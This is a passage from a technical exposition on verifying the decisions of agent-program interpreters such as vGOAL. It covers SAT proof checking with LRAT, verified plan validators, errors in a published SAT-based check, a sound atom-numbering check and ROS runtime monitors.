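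Pnueli and colleagues require only that the source program allow everything the compiled program does, not that the two programs be equivalent. Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, made the same choice for a tool that checks optimisations in LLVM, a framework used by many compilers. Optimisations often change what a piece of code means in ways the language permits, so a test for exact equivalence would reject correct optimisations.

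A validator can itself be proved correct. *Formal verification of translation validators* presents two validators, with correctness proofs in Coq, for optimisations that reorder instructions. A verified compiler can then include an unproved optimisation, because the validator checks every output of the optimisation. An agent interpreter could work the same way, with a verified reasoning cycle that calls a fast, unproved search procedure and checks each answer.

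### Proofs from SAT solvers

SAT solvers show how to check a negative answer. A SAT solver receives a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several statements to be true, and looks for a way to satisfy them all. If it finds one, anyone can check it against each clause. If it reports that none exists, there is no solution to check, so modern solvers also write a proof of that result.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with two statements, x and y, and four clauses:

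1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A proof that these clauses contradict each other takes two steps. The first adds clause 5, which is x, with the hint "1, 2". To check it, suppose x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which violates clause 2, so x must be true. The second step adds the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, with the hint "5, 3, 4". Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and that violates clause 4.

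The hints come from a format called LRAT. In earlier formats, the solver listed only the new clauses, and the checker had to search for the old clauses that justified each one. An LRAT checker follows the hints instead of searching, so it can be small enough to verify. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), which introduced LRAT, describes a process in which the solver writes a proof without hints, an unverified tool adds them, and a verified checker accepts or rejects the result. The unverified tool might even turn an incorrect proof into a correct one, which does no harm. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking an LRAT proof now takes less time than finding it with CaDiCaL, a leading solver.

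Proof checkers that haven't been proved correct have turned out to contain serious errors. Philipp found that one popular LRAT checker accepted an empty clause with no hints, and so wrongly confirmed that a satisfiable formula was contradictory. Another tool read the number −010 as −8, because a leading zero marks base 8 in some programming languages.

Philipp's own LRAT checker has a machine-checked proof and, on a single processor thread, runs as fast as the fastest unverified one. AI agents wrote all of its code and proofs, and a person reviewed the specification. Using agents this way makes both output checking and full program proofs less work, so easier proofs are not by themselves a reason to prefer either method.

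A checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong problem. Philipp tested a solver called Sundance on a script that added an assumption, withdrew it and then asked a question. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, reported a contradiction and supplied a proof, which the verified LRAT checker accepted. The proof was valid only for a problem that still included the assumption. A similar error can occur in agent programs when the interpreter expands rules with variables. If it expands the robot's rule for every bay except bay 2, a checker given only the expanded rules will approve a result with no permission for bay 2, even when that bay is free. The checker has to work from the original program, or something else has to check the expansion.

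### A verified plan validator

Automated planning is closer to what an agent does. A planner receives a description of the starting situation, the possible actions and a goal, usually in the standard language PDDL, and returns a sequence of actions. A plan validator checks that the sequence works by following it from the start, so it needs no extra witness. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, built what was, to their knowledge, the first validator with a machine-checked proof.

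They began by defining a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL. A state M is a set of facts, and any fact not in it counts as false. Each action α has a precondition, a set of facts to delete and a set of facts to add. The central definition says when a sequence of actions leads from M to M′:

$$\text{path}(M,\,[\,],\,M') \iff M = M'$$

$$\text{path}(M,\;\alpha\cdot\pi,\;M') \iff M \models \text{pre}(\alpha) \;\wedge\; \text{path}\big((M \setminus \text{del}(\alpha)) \cup \text{add}(\alpha),\;\pi,\;M'\big)$$

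An empty plan leaves the state unchanged. A plan that begins with α works if α's precondition holds now and the rest of the plan works from the state α produces. For the delivery robot, driving to bay 1 could require `holding` and `free(bay1)`, delete `free(bay1)` and add `at(bay1)`. A plan that drives two robots to bay 1, one after the other, would fail at the second drive because the first deletes `free(bay1)`. A plan is valid if it leads from the starting state to a state where the goal holds.

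The definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines in Isabelle. The corresponding code takes 224 lines in VAL, the standard validator, written in C++, and 163 in INVAL, which was designed to follow the PDDL definition closely. The shorter definition is easier for people to review, but the line counts are only a rough comparison because the three tools support different features.

Abdulaziz and Lammich also tested the definition by proving facts that ought to follow from it. For instance, they proved that a plan whose actions all have arguments of the right types can never produce a badly formed state. They then wrote a faster version that replaces mathematical sets with search trees and looks up each action only once, and they proved this theorem about it:

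$$\text{check}(P,\pi)\ \text{accepts} \iff P \text{ is well formed and } \pi \text{ is a valid plan for } P$$

This theorem guarantees that the validator accepts only valid plans, which is all a checker needs, and also that it accepts every valid plan. Isabelle exported the validator as Standard ML code. The proof does not cover the parser that reads the PDDL files or the command-line program that displays the verdict.

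The three validators were compared on plans that a well-known planner produced for problems from international planning competitions. The table gives each validator's longest time, in seconds, for three groups of problems in which all three validators accepted the same number of plans.

| Problems | Plans accepted | VAL | INVAL | Verified validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 406 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
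| Rover | 70 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Visitall | 70 | 0.53 | 50.99 | 1.30 |

The verified validator was always much faster than INVAL and usually close to VAL's speed. On the hardest Visitall problem, it took about two and a half times as long as VAL, but still little more than a second.

VAL crashed on 111 of the competition problems. Abdulaziz and Lammich also found errors that the competition problems had not revealed:

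- VAL could confuse different facts. If an action required `P` to hold for the objects `OA` and `OB`, VAL accepted it when `P` held for `O` and `AOB`, apparently because the names look the same when run together. It could therefore approve a plan that does not work.
- VAL sometimes rejected a valid plan that contained an action with no preconditions.
- INVAL ran forever on some problems whose types referred to each other in a circle.

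Approving a wrong result is the most worrying error for output checking, because it gives false confidence. The theorem rules out this kind of error.

In one remaining disagreement, VAL and INVAL accepted a woodworking problem that contained an empty list of objects, but the verified validator rejected it because the published grammar it followed requires at least one object. The theorem cannot show which reading of PDDL is right, so people have to decide.

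*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) extends the approach to actions that take time. But for a robot, a valid plan is only as reliable as the description of the world it was checked against. The validator assumes that only the planned actions change the state, so it would approve a drive to bay 1 that fails when another vehicle gets there first. An agent's reasoning cycle exists largely to deal with such changes, and a check has to run again in every cycle.

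### What checking cannot guarantee

A checker can only check a result that it receives. If the interpreter freezes after loading its program, the checker never rejects anything and the robot never moves. A checker can also stop a working system if it is too strict. Philipp's checkers may reject a correct proof, since the theorem about them guarantees only that whatever they accept is right. A checker that rejected everything would also satisfy that theorem. Abdulaziz and Lammich's theorem rules out such a checker, which is a good reason to prove, where possible, that a checker accepts all correct results as well as only correct ones.

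A rejection means that the decision y or its witness w is wrong, but doesn't show which, so the checker may block a correct decision that came with a bad witness. The checker also doesn't repair or replace what it rejects, so the robot still needs something safe to do, such as stopping or using a simpler backup.

Checking a negative claim, such as the claim that no plan exists, requires its own evidence. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2023), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, found that a leading planner sometimes falsely reported that no plan of a certain length existed. A plan validator cannot catch this error because it has no plan to check. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) addresses this kind of claim with certificates that a verified checker can test.

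An agent interpreter makes a negative claim whenever it reports that no plan applies. If both bays are full, the delivery robot's witness need only list one missing condition for each plan, here `free(bay1)` and `free(bay2)`. When the agent derives facts from rules, the witness has to show that a condition does not follow from the beliefs and rules. For a finite set of rules without negation, the witness can be any set of facts that contains the beliefs, satisfies every rule and lacks the condition. The minimal model is a subset of every such set, so it must lack the condition too.

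Negation makes checking outputs harder. Answer-set programming is a family of languages with rules much like vGOAL's but fewer restrictions on negation. As a result, a program may have several solutions or none. Checking a proposed solution is easy, but showing that none exists requires a long proof. Philipp had AI agents modify clingo, a widely used solver for these programs, to write such proofs. The modified solver is about 16% slower. The work also revealed that part of the original solver could report "no solution" for a program that has two solutions.

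If a language lets plans call arbitrary programs, no method can always supply a witness. McConnell and colleagues prove this for running any given program on any given input. An algorithm that always returned either the program's output with a witness or a proof that the program never stops would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Checking one result at a time also misses some errors that develop over a run. Suppose the robot keeps its jobs in a priority queue, which should always hand out the most urgent job. A checker that is given only the job handed out cannot determine whether a more urgent one is still waiting. McConnell and colleagues describe a delayed check that takes little computation. It records that every remaining job must be no more urgent than the one just handed out, and tests each job against that record when the job leaves the queue. By then the robot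 may have finished the wrong job. McConnell and colleagues also prove that a checker that catches every such error immediately must do about as much work as the queue itself.

The same checker can give immediate results with little computation if the data structure returns more information. An ordered dictionary keeps its items sorted and returns each new item's position, so the checker only has to compare the new item with its neighbours. Designers of an interpreter can likewise make its decisions easier to check by having it return more information than the robot needs.

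The checker can guarantee safety properties of a whole run if it tests every transition. To do this, it must keep its own copy of the state at the end of each cycle and use it as the start of the next. If it accepts every step, the semantics allows the run so far, by the same induction as in the simulation argument. Any safety property proved from the semantics then holds up to that point. The checker still cannot guarantee progress, because the semantics permits each attempt to take the blocked road to bay 1.

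The checker must also accept every result that the semantics allows. In the warehouse, A–2, B–1 and D–4 is as good an assignment as the original one, and the same witness works for both. A checker that computed its own move and compared it with the interpreter's would reject correct decisions. The checker must require a particular choice only where the language or the programmer's selection function fixes it.

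### Which parts of the reasoning cycle are cheap to check

These limits affect some parts of an agent's reasoning cycle more than others.

| Part of the cycle | What the checker has to test | Is it cheap? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an event, plan or intention | The choice is one of those on offer | Yes, unless the language demands the best one |
| Finding plans that match an event | Every plan in the set matches, and every plan left out does not | Yes, in one pass through the plans |
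| Deriving facts from a finite set of rules | The result contains the beliefs, obeys the rules and contains nothing unsupported | Yes, with a witness for the last condition |
| Showing that a plan applies | Its context follows from the beliefs | Yes, with the derivation as a witness |
| Showing that no plan applies | Each plan has a condition that does not follow | For finite rules without negation; otherwise it can be hard or impossible |
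| Updating beliefs | The new beliefs are the old ones plus the stated changes | Yes, if the checker keeps the old beliefs |
| Updating intentions and handling failures | The new stacks of plans are ones that the semantics allows | Often not |
| Making progress over many cycles | The agent eventually achieves its goals | No, a single result cannot show it |

Intentions are hard to check because the checker has to include most of the language's rules. When an agent gives up on a plan and switches to a backup, a CAN checker would have to confirm that none of the rules allowed the first plan to continue. A checker that can do this for every kind of step may be nearly as complicated as the interpreter, and it would need a proof of similar size.

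vGOAL is better suited to output checking than AgentSpeak or CAN. It has no stacks of partly executed plans, and its decisions come from repeated minimal-model calculations over finite sets of rules.

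## The SAT check built into the vGOAL interpreter

In 2024, Yang and Holvoet built an output check into the vGOAL interpreter. Each time the interpreter computes a minimal model, the check turns the rules and the result into a logical formula and gives it to a SAT solver. If the solver finds the formula contradictory, the interpreter stops. The check added very little time in experiments with three robots. However, the algorithm printed in the paper rejects some correct results and accepts some wrong ones. A sound check is possible, and it is simpler because it doesn't need a SAT solver.

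### Five calculations in each cycle

A vGOAL program contains several sets of rules, and the interpreter applies one set at a time. Yang and Holvoet illustrate them in their 2023 definition of the language with robots that carry workpieces between stations:

| Stage | Rules | Example, in words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knowledge base | A workpiece at station 4 is available |
| 2 | Constraints | If the robot wants to hold an available workpiece, is docked at station 4 and holds nothing, it should try to pick the workpiece up |
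| 3 | Actions | If it should try to pick up a workpiece, it may perform the pick-up action |
| 4 | Messages | If it needs to go to a location, it asks whether the location is free |
| 5 | Events | After a fatal error, it drops all its goals |

Suppose a robot is docked at station 4, where workpiece 2 lies, and its goal is to hold that workpiece. Stage 1 derives `available(2)`. Stage 2 derives `A(2)`, which records that picking up workpiece 2 would serve the current goal. Stage 3 derives `pickup(2)` from `A(2)`. The robot sends messages only if it finds no action to perform.

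At each stage, the interpreter first removes the variables by expanding each rule over its finite domain. It then calculates a minimal model from the expanded rules and the results of earlier stages. For example, if S is the result of stage 1 and C is the set of constraint rules, stage 2 produces

$$\text{MinModel}(S \cup C) \setminus S$$

which is everything the constraint rules add to what the robot already knew. After the fifth stage, the agents exchange messages and the interpreter updates their beliefs and goals. Performing `pickup(2)` adds `holding(2)` and deletes `on(2,4)`.

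The published formula for stage 5 seems to contain a mistake. It subtracts everything that the event rules derive without any incoming messages. The rule that drops all goals after a fatal error needs no message, so under this formula a broken robot would keep its goals, although according to the accompanying text, it should drop them. A checker written from the formula would reject the intended behaviour.

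### How the check works

The check runs after each of the five minimal-model calculations. Let T be the starting facts and expanded rules that go into the calculation, and M the set that comes out. An atom is a single statement without variables, such as `free(bay1)`. The formula is meant to express four requirements:

- Every starting fact and every atom in M is true.
- Every atom that appears in a rule but not in M or the starting facts is false.
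- Every rule holds.
- Every derived atom is the conclusion of some rule whose conditions are all true.

The result should break the third requirement if the interpreter failed to derive something it should have, and the fourth if it derived something without justification. When a derived atom is not the conclusion of any rule, the algorithm outputs a contradiction.

The interpreter goes on to the next stage only if the solver finds the formula satisfiable, so the robot never acts on a rejected result. (Stopping can itself be dangerous for a robot that is already moving.)

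The check doesn't cover how the interpreter removes variables, exchanges messages or updates beliefs and goals. If the interpreter failed to delete `on(2,4)` after the robot picked up workpiece 2, the next cycle would start from a false belief, and the check would pass whatever correctly followed from it. Yang and Holvoet chose to check minimal-model generation because they consider it much more complex and error-prone than removing variables or exchanging messages. They know the code, so their judgement deserves weight. But the one fault they have documented in this interpreter, the disagreement about Location5, was in the loop that waits for robots, and this check would not have caught it.

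### The three-robot experiments

Yang and Holvoet ran the interpreter with and without the check on a system of three mobile robots with four deliveries to make. All four deliveries succeeded in the first experiment, while the fourth delivery had a non-fatal error in another and a fatal error in the remaining one. Each run lasted six to eight minutes, with new sensor data every half second.

Most of the sensor data repeated what the interpreter already knew. In that case it makes no decision and calls no solver, so the two versions took almost the same time over a whole run. To measure the cost of the check itself, Yang and Holvoet removed the repetitions and timed individual decisions. These are some of their figures:

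| Step | Robots with a goal | Solver calls | Seconds without the check | Seconds with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 352 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 11 | 3 | 309 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 26 | 2 | 78 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 33 | 1 | 182 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The check never added more than 0.06 seconds. In the steps listed for the error-free run, more than 3,000 solver calls added about 0.6 seconds to 9.2 seconds of computing, or roughly 6%. Even without the check, some decisions took longer than the half second between sensor updates, so making the interpreter faster would have to begin with its other parts.

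The results show no solver calls at the step where the fatal error occurs, although the interpreter spent 0.40 seconds there working on new information. The paper doesn't explain why. If that step included a minimal-model calculation, nothing checked the result.

The experiments measured only the check's overhead. It raised no alarms in any of them, but Yang and Holvoet did not plant any faults in the interpreter, so the results are little evidence of how well the check detects errors.

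### Errors in the printed algorithm

Yang and Holvoet state that their formula is satisfiable exactly when the result is the minimal model. Working by hand through the algorithm in the 2024 workshop version of the paper shows that this is false.

One error is in how the algorithm translates rules. A rule such as "a and b → e" is equivalent to a single clause, but the algorithm writes two:

$$\text{correct: } \neg a \vee \neg b \vee e \qquad\qquad \text{printed: } (\neg a \vee e) \wedge (\neg b \vee e)$$

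According to the printed clauses, either a or b alone is enough for e, which is a much stronger claim than the rule makes.

In the delivery-robot example, the robot has a parcel and only bay 1 is free, so the correct result is {`holding`, `free(bay1)`, `may_move(bay1)`}. The printed translation of the bay 2 rule includes the clause "not `holding`, or `may_move(bay2)`". Since `holding` is true, `may_move(bay2)` must be true as well. But the formula also requires `may_move(bay2)` to be false, because it is not in the result. The solver therefore reports a contradiction, and the interpreter stops even though the result is correct. This happens whenever only some of a rule's conditions are satisfied and its conclusion is not in the result.

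The paper's first example, meant to show a correct result passing the check, has this problem. One of its rules is "c and not d → f", and c, d and f are all false in the result. The printed output contains the clauses "d or f", "not d" and "not f", so no assignment can satisfy it. Yang and Holvoet nevertheless call it satisfiable and list an assignment in which d and f are both false.

The check needs to require some rules' conclusions to be false, so the algorithm cannot avoid these contradictions by dropping that requirement. The pseudocode is not entirely clear about the requirement, but the worked examples include it. In the third example, the facts are a₁ and a₂, the rule is "a₁ and a₂ → e", and the result wrongly lacks e. Without the clause "not e", the solver could make e true, and the check would accept the incomplete result.

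Another error lets wrong results through. Suppose two rules can derive e, one from a₁ and a₂, the other from b₁ and b₂. The formula should say that both conditions of at least one rule are true, and the worked example expresses this correctly in four clauses:

$$(a_1 \vee b_1) \wedge (a_1 \vee b_2) \wedge (a_2 \vee b_1) \wedge (a_2 \vee b_2)$$

But when only one rule can derive e, the algorithm puts both of that rule's conditions in the same clause, so the formula requires a₁ or a₂ when it should require both.

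This would make the check miss a stale permission when it is dangerous. Suppose a robot has a parcel, and its program has one bay and one rule, `holding and free(bay1) → may_move(bay1)`. Another vehicle has taken the bay, so the only belief is `holding`, but a faulty interpreter returns {`holding`, `may_move(bay1)`}. The formula requires "`holding` or `free(bay1)`", which is true because the robot has a parcel. Every other clause is also true, so the solver finds the formula satisfiable and the robot drives into the occupied bay. With the two-bay program, the check would stop the robot, but only because of the bad clause about bay 2, which would also stop it after a correct result.

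The paper's proof sketch misses both errors. It assumes that the clauses for the rules are equivalent to the rules. It also includes the claim that any unjustified atom triggers the built-in contradiction, but this is true only of atoms that no rule has as its conclusion. A rule for `may_move(bay1)` exists, so that atom doesn't trigger the contradiction even when the rule's conditions don't hold.

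### Does the code contain the same errors?

The experiments suggest that the code differs from the printed algorithm. Yang and Holvoet's 2023 description of the three-robot system includes an event rule with no variables. Under this rule, a robot drops its goal if there is a non-fatal error and it has not yet changed its goal. When nothing has gone wrong, only the second condition is true, but the printed translation would still require the robot to drop its goal, contradicting the correct result. If the 2024 program included this rule, the printed check should have stopped every run at the first decision.

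The number of solver calls is further evidence for this. With one check per stage, three robots would need 15 calls per step, or 20 with the additional software agent that assigns locations, but the table reports as many as 352. The code may call the solver separately for each rule that fires. That would explain the lack of alarms, because the conditions and conclusion of such a rule are all true, so the bad clauses raise no alarm. But such a check could not detect that the interpreter had failed to derive a fact.

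The published chapter is two pages longer than the workshop version and may contain corrections. Its abstract still includes Yang and Holvoet's claim from the workshop version that the algorithm generates a satisfiable formula "only if the result is correct". In slides for a 2023 talk, Yang and Holvoet describe the interpreter's correctness as future work, "partly proved using SAT solver".

### Facts that support each other

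Repairing both errors would make each rule one clause and require every derived atom to have a rule whose conditions are all true. The check would then give the right answer for both versions of the delivery robot, but it could still accept a wrong result.

A program with no starting facts and the rules "p → q" and "q → p" has an empty minimal model, because no fact triggers either rule. If the interpreter instead returns {p, q}, both rules hold, and p and q each follow from a rule whose condition is true. The repaired check therefore accepts this result. The printed check does too, since neither of its errors affects rules with a single condition.

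The underlying problem is that a supported model need not be minimal. In *Fages' Theorem and Answer Set Programming*, Babovich, Erdem and Lifschitz call a set closed if it obeys every rule, and supported if each of its members is the conclusion of some rule whose conditions hold. (A starting fact counts as a rule with no conditions.) The set {p, q} is closed and supported, but it isn't minimal, because p and q are each supported only by the other.

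The repaired formula is a version of Clark's completion, which Keith Clark introduced in 1978. The completion combines all the rules for an atom into one statement, which says that the atom is true exactly when the conditions of at least one of its rules hold. For the delivery robot, it includes

$$\text{may\_move(bay1)} \;\equiv\; \text{holding} \wedge \text{free(bay1)}$$

This has the right meaning. For the program with p and q, the completion requires only that p be equivalent to q, so both can be true or both false.

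François Fages proved in 1994 that the completion has no unwanted models if we can number the atoms so that, in every rule, each condition without a "not" has a lower number than the conclusion. The delivery robot's rules meet this condition, with beliefs numbered 0 and permissions numbered 1. The rules for p and q fail it, because p and q would each need a lower number than the other.

vGOAL doesn't require programs to pass this test. Its syntax forbids recursion through negation but allows rules without negation to go round in a circle. Such circles are common in programs about routes. Take the rule "if x is reachable and the way from x to y is open, then y is reachable". A warehouse has a door between the depot and bay 3, and an open corridor that runs both ways between bay 3 and bay 4. While the door is open, the robot can reach both bays from the depot. When the door closes, it can reach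 neither.

An interpreter could save time by keeping the previous cycle's results and deleting only those that have lost their support. After the door closes, it would check `reachable(bay3)` and find that bay 4 is reachable and the corridor is open. It would then check `reachable(bay4)` and find that bay 3 is reachable. It would keep both, and the robot would set off for a bay behind a closed door. Both the repaired check and the printed check would accept this result. The printed check would also reject the correct result, because the depot is reachable and the bad clauses ignore the condition that the door is open.

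Babovich and colleagues describe the same failure in a program that looks for round trips through a graph. Their graph has two points, each connected only to itself. The completion has a model in which the second point is reachable from the first, because the second point's reachability is justified by itself.

Lin and Zhao (2004), in *ASSAT*, showed how to remove such models from the completion. They define a loop as a group of atoms that depend on one another through unnegated conditions (those without "not"). *Exact ASP Counting with Compact Encodings* (2023) explains that the atoms in a loop cannot make themselves true. They need support from a rule that concludes one of them without using any of the others as an unnegated condition. For each loop, Lin and Zhao add a formula to the completion that requires this outside support. The loop of p and q has no such rule, so the added formula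 excludes {p, q}. In the warehouse, the only outside support for bays 3 and 4 comes from the depot through the door.

Once every loop has its formula, the models of the completion match the correct results exactly. But Lin and Zhao point out that a program can have exponentially many loops, so writing out all the formulas may be impractical. A checker doesn't need to write them all out, because the interpreter can show how it derived the particular result it produced.

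### A sound check that numbers the derived atoms

The interpreter can record the order in which it derives facts by giving every starting fact the number 0 and numbering each derived atom when adding it to the result. These numbers are the witness. In the counter-based interpreter described earlier, recording them would take one extra instruction each time a rule fires.

Let B be the starting facts, M the result and ρ(a) the number of atom a. As before, K_r and h_r are the conditions and the conclusion of rule r. For rules without negation, the checker tests three things:

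1. Every starting fact is in M.
2. For every rule r, if all of K_r is in M, then h_r is in M.
3. For every a in M that is not a starting fact, there is a rule r with h_r = a such that every k in K_r is in M and ρ(k) < ρ(a).

If all three hold, M is the minimal model. To prove this, let L be the minimal model. The first two conditions ensure that M contains the starting facts and obeys the rules. L is contained in every such set, so M contains everything in L.

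It remains to show that M contains nothing extra. Suppose it does, and let a be an extra atom with the lowest number. L contains all the starting facts, so a must be a derived atom. By the third condition, some rule derives a from atoms in M with lower numbers. None of those atoms can be extra, so they all belong to L. But L obeys the rule, so a belongs to L too, which contradicts our assumption.

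Babovich and colleagues use the same argument to prove their generalisation of Fages's theorem. Fages requires the numbers to suit every rule in the program, while Babovich and colleagues require this only for rules whose conclusion and unnegated conditions all belong to the result. The check above needs only one suitable rule per derived atom, so it also works for programs with loops.

When the warehouse door is open, for instance, the interpreter can give `reachable(bay3)` the number 1 and `reachable(bay4)` the number 2. The rule from bay 4 back to bay 3 has a condition with a higher number than its conclusion, but this doesn't matter because `reachable(bay3)` already has a suitable rule from the depot. After the door closes, `reachable(bay3)` and `reachable(bay4)` would each need a higher number than the other. No numbering can satisfy this, so the checker rejects the stale result.

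The order in which a correct interpreter fires its rules gives a numbering that passes the check, so every correct result has one. vGOAL's designers therefore don't need to ban loops to use the check. Ilkka Niemelä used a similar idea, level rankings, in 2008. According to *On Relation between Constraint Answer Set Programming and Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2017), these rankings characterise the correct results of a large class of logic programs by numbering their atoms.

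Numbering the atoms would also help with a proposal that Yang and Holvoet make for BDI languages. They suggest that a checker for these languages needs to show only that every derived atom follows from the starting facts and the rules, so it could leave out the clauses that make the other atoms false. Their algorithm does not work without those clauses, even with its other errors repaired, because the solver can make `free(bay1)` true and so justify an unsupported `may_move(bay1)`. With numbered atoms, the third condition alone is enough to show that every derived atom follows, since the proof that M contains nothing extra doesn't use the other two.

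The closest existing tool is for Datalog, a database language whose rules resemble vGOAL's. *Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean* (Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues) presents a checker, proved correct in Lean, that validates the results of a Datalog program. Its witnesses are either proof trees or graphs that show which facts support which. The graphs must contain no cycles, so that facts cannot support each other in a circle. The numbers serve the same purpose here.

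An interpreter's minimal-model generation can also be fully proved correct. Benzaken, Contejean and Dumbrava verified a Datalog engine with stratified negation in Rocq in 2017. vGOAL's designers could follow either example for this stage, but the other stages would still need separate work.

### Rules with negated conditions

Negation makes the correct result harder to define. Suppose the robot's only belief is `holding` and its only rule is `holding and not blocked(bay1) → may_move(bay1)`. The robot should get permission to move, which gives {`holding`, `may_move(bay1)`}. But {`holding`, `blocked(bay1)`} also obeys the rule, because `not blocked(bay1)` is false in it. The only smaller set that contains `holding` is {`holding`} itself, which breaks the rule. Both larger sets therefore meet vGOAL's definition of a minimal model, even though the second contains an obstacle that nobody reported.

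Processing the rules in layers gives the intended result. A program has layers if we can assign each atom to a layer so that, in every rule, the conditions without "not" are in the conclusion's layer or a lower one, and the negated conditions are in a strictly lower one. Here `blocked(bay1)` is in the lower layer and `may_move(bay1)` is in the upper one. No rule or belief supports `blocked(bay1)`, so it is already false when the interpreter considers `may_move(bay1)`.

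The numbered check needs only a small change to handle negation. In its second and third conditions, a rule now counts as applicable if all of its unnegated conditions are in M and none of its negated conditions are. Only the unnegated conditions need lower numbers. The program must also have layers, which a tool can test in advance.

The proof works upward from the lowest layer, which has no negated conditions, so the earlier proof for rules without negation applies to it directly. For each higher layer, suppose M agrees with the intended result on every layer below. Each negated condition in the current layer's rules refers to a lower layer, so it has the same value in M and in the intended result. We can therefore delete the rules that have a false negated condition and remove the negated conditions from the others. The remaining rules have no negation, and the atoms already settled in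 lower layers become additional starting facts. The earlier proof applies to these rules, so M also agrees with the intended result on the current layer.

The layer test has to cover the whole set of rules. In their 2025 paper on the semantic gap, Yang and Holvoet describe the restriction as "no negative recursion within each rule". This could be just loose wording, but it would permit the following two rules together:

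- `not may_move(bay2) → may_move(bay1)`
- `not may_move(bay1) → may_move(bay2)`

Neither rule refers back to its own conclusion. Yet permission for bay 1 alone and permission for bay 2 alone would both pass the numbered check, because the program has no layers and the rules don't determine which permission to grant. If vGOAL allowed such programs, its semantics would have to define whether an interpreter may choose between the two.

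### Why the check needs no SAT solver

A SAT solver is useful for finding a combination of true and false values that works when many are possible. Babovich and colleagues used one to plan how to rearrange blocks. They first proved that every model of their program's completion could be numbered suitably, so they could safely give the completion to a solver. In their largest problem, with 19 blocks and 10 steps, the SAT solver's search took 7 seconds, compared with 101 seconds for a specialised program.

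Yang and Holvoet's check doesn't require a search, because its formula makes every atom in the result true and every other atom in the rules false, leaving only one assignment. A short loop can test whether each clause contains a true literal. In the paper's first example, the clause "d or f" fails this test because both d and f are false.

Turning the problem into clauses can also make it much larger. If ten rules with three conditions each can derive the same atom, the formula needs one clause for every way of choosing a condition from each rule, or 3¹⁰ = 59,049 clauses. The numbered check has to test at most 30 conditions to find a suitable rule for that atom, and can test fewer if the interpreter also records which rule it used. It also needs no encoding or solver, so there is less code to trust.

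A solver is still useful if nobody can change the interpreter to record the numbers. For rules without negation, a program can first test directly that the result contains the starting facts and satisfies the rules, then use the solver to look for a smaller set that does the same. The program writes each rule as a correct clause, sets the starting facts to true and everything outside the result to false, and adds a clause requiring at least one derived atom to be false. If the solver finds a solution, the result is not minimal and the interpreter should stop. For p and q, the solver would find the empty set.

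A solution then means that the result is wrong, whereas in Yang and Holvoet's design it means that the result is correct. Even here, the solver doesn't have to guess, because it can start from the facts and keep applying the rules until it has derived every atom in the result or can derive nothing more. In effect, the check recomputes the minimal model with a separately written program and compares it with the result.

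## Monitoring actions and testing against a reference implementation

Engineers can also guard against interpreter mistakes without checking every result against the semantics. One way is to monitor the robot's actions and block dangerous ones. This can make a robot with a faulty interpreter safer, but it doesn't show whether the interpreter's decisions are right. Another way is to compare the interpreter with a reference implementation on many generated inputs before anyone relies on it. This does test the decisions, but only on those inputs.

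### Safe actions and correct decisions

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a running system and reacts when the system's actions break a stated rule. For the delivery robot, the rule might be that it never drives into an occupied bay. To apply this rule, the monitor needs data on where the robot is going and what is in the bay. It doesn't use the agent program or the language's semantics, so it cannot check whether the interpreter was right to derive the permission.

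| Situation when the robot drives to bay 1 | Does the semantics permit the drive? | Is the drive safe? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has a parcel and correctly believes the bay is free | Yes | Yes |
| The robot has no parcel, but the interpreter derives permission anyway, and the bay is empty | No | Yes |
| The robot has a parcel, and its sensor wrongly reports an occupied bay as free | Yes | No |
| The interpreter keeps an old permission after another vehicle has taken the bay | No | No |

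An output check would stop the drives in the second and fourth rows. A monitor with its own sensor would stop those in the third and fourth, but one that used the robot's faulty sensor would miss the third.

*Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (Yang and Holvoet, 2022) proposed a safety check for GOAL-style decisions before the two built the SAT check. It looks for the required safety facts in the minimal model, and they expected this lookup to take constant time. But the decision-making code computes that model, so the check has the same weakness as the earlier battery example, and a monitor outside the interpreter avoids that weakness.

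### How a temporal rule becomes a monitor

Many robots run on ROS, the Robot Operating System, a collection of software that lets a robot's components exchange messages. ROSMonitoring is a tool that generates monitors for these messages. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, extended it to ROS actions, which are long-running jobs such as driving to a location. They tested it on a simulated robot with a wheeled base and an arm. One of their rules forbids new arm movements while the robot is driving:

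$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{arm\_request} \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{navigation\_active})$$

G means "at every moment". An engineer turns the rule into a working monitor as follows:

1. The engineer lists the actions to watch in a configuration file.
2. A generator writes the monitor and reroutes the robot's messages through it.
3. While the robot runs, the monitor sends each message to a separate program, called the oracle, and waits for a verdict.
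4. The oracle works out which parts of the rule are true and evaluates it.
5. The monitor forwards the message or rejects the request.

No single message states whether the robot is driving, so the oracle has to remember. It needs only one bit, which becomes true when the navigation software accepts a goal and false when that software reports that the goal has ended:

$$\text{active}_{\text{new}} = \text{accepted} \;\vee\; (\text{active}_{\text{old}} \wedge \neg\,\text{ended})$$

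The oracle can therefore detect a forbidden request before it reaches the arm. It could not detect a violation of "every parcel eventually arrives", because a late parcel might still arrive. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) explains that a monitor can also return the verdict that it has too little information.

In one of Paltrinieri and Ferrando's tests, the arm received a request to move during a five-metre drive. The monitor kept the arm still while the robot drove on, whereas the arm moved when there was no monitor. In another test, the gripper received a request to open while it was carrying a box, and the robot dropped the box only when there was no monitor. Another rule allows driving only when the arm is folded or in its carrying position. Every drive in the tests obeyed that rule, so the tests did not show the monitor rejecting a drive.

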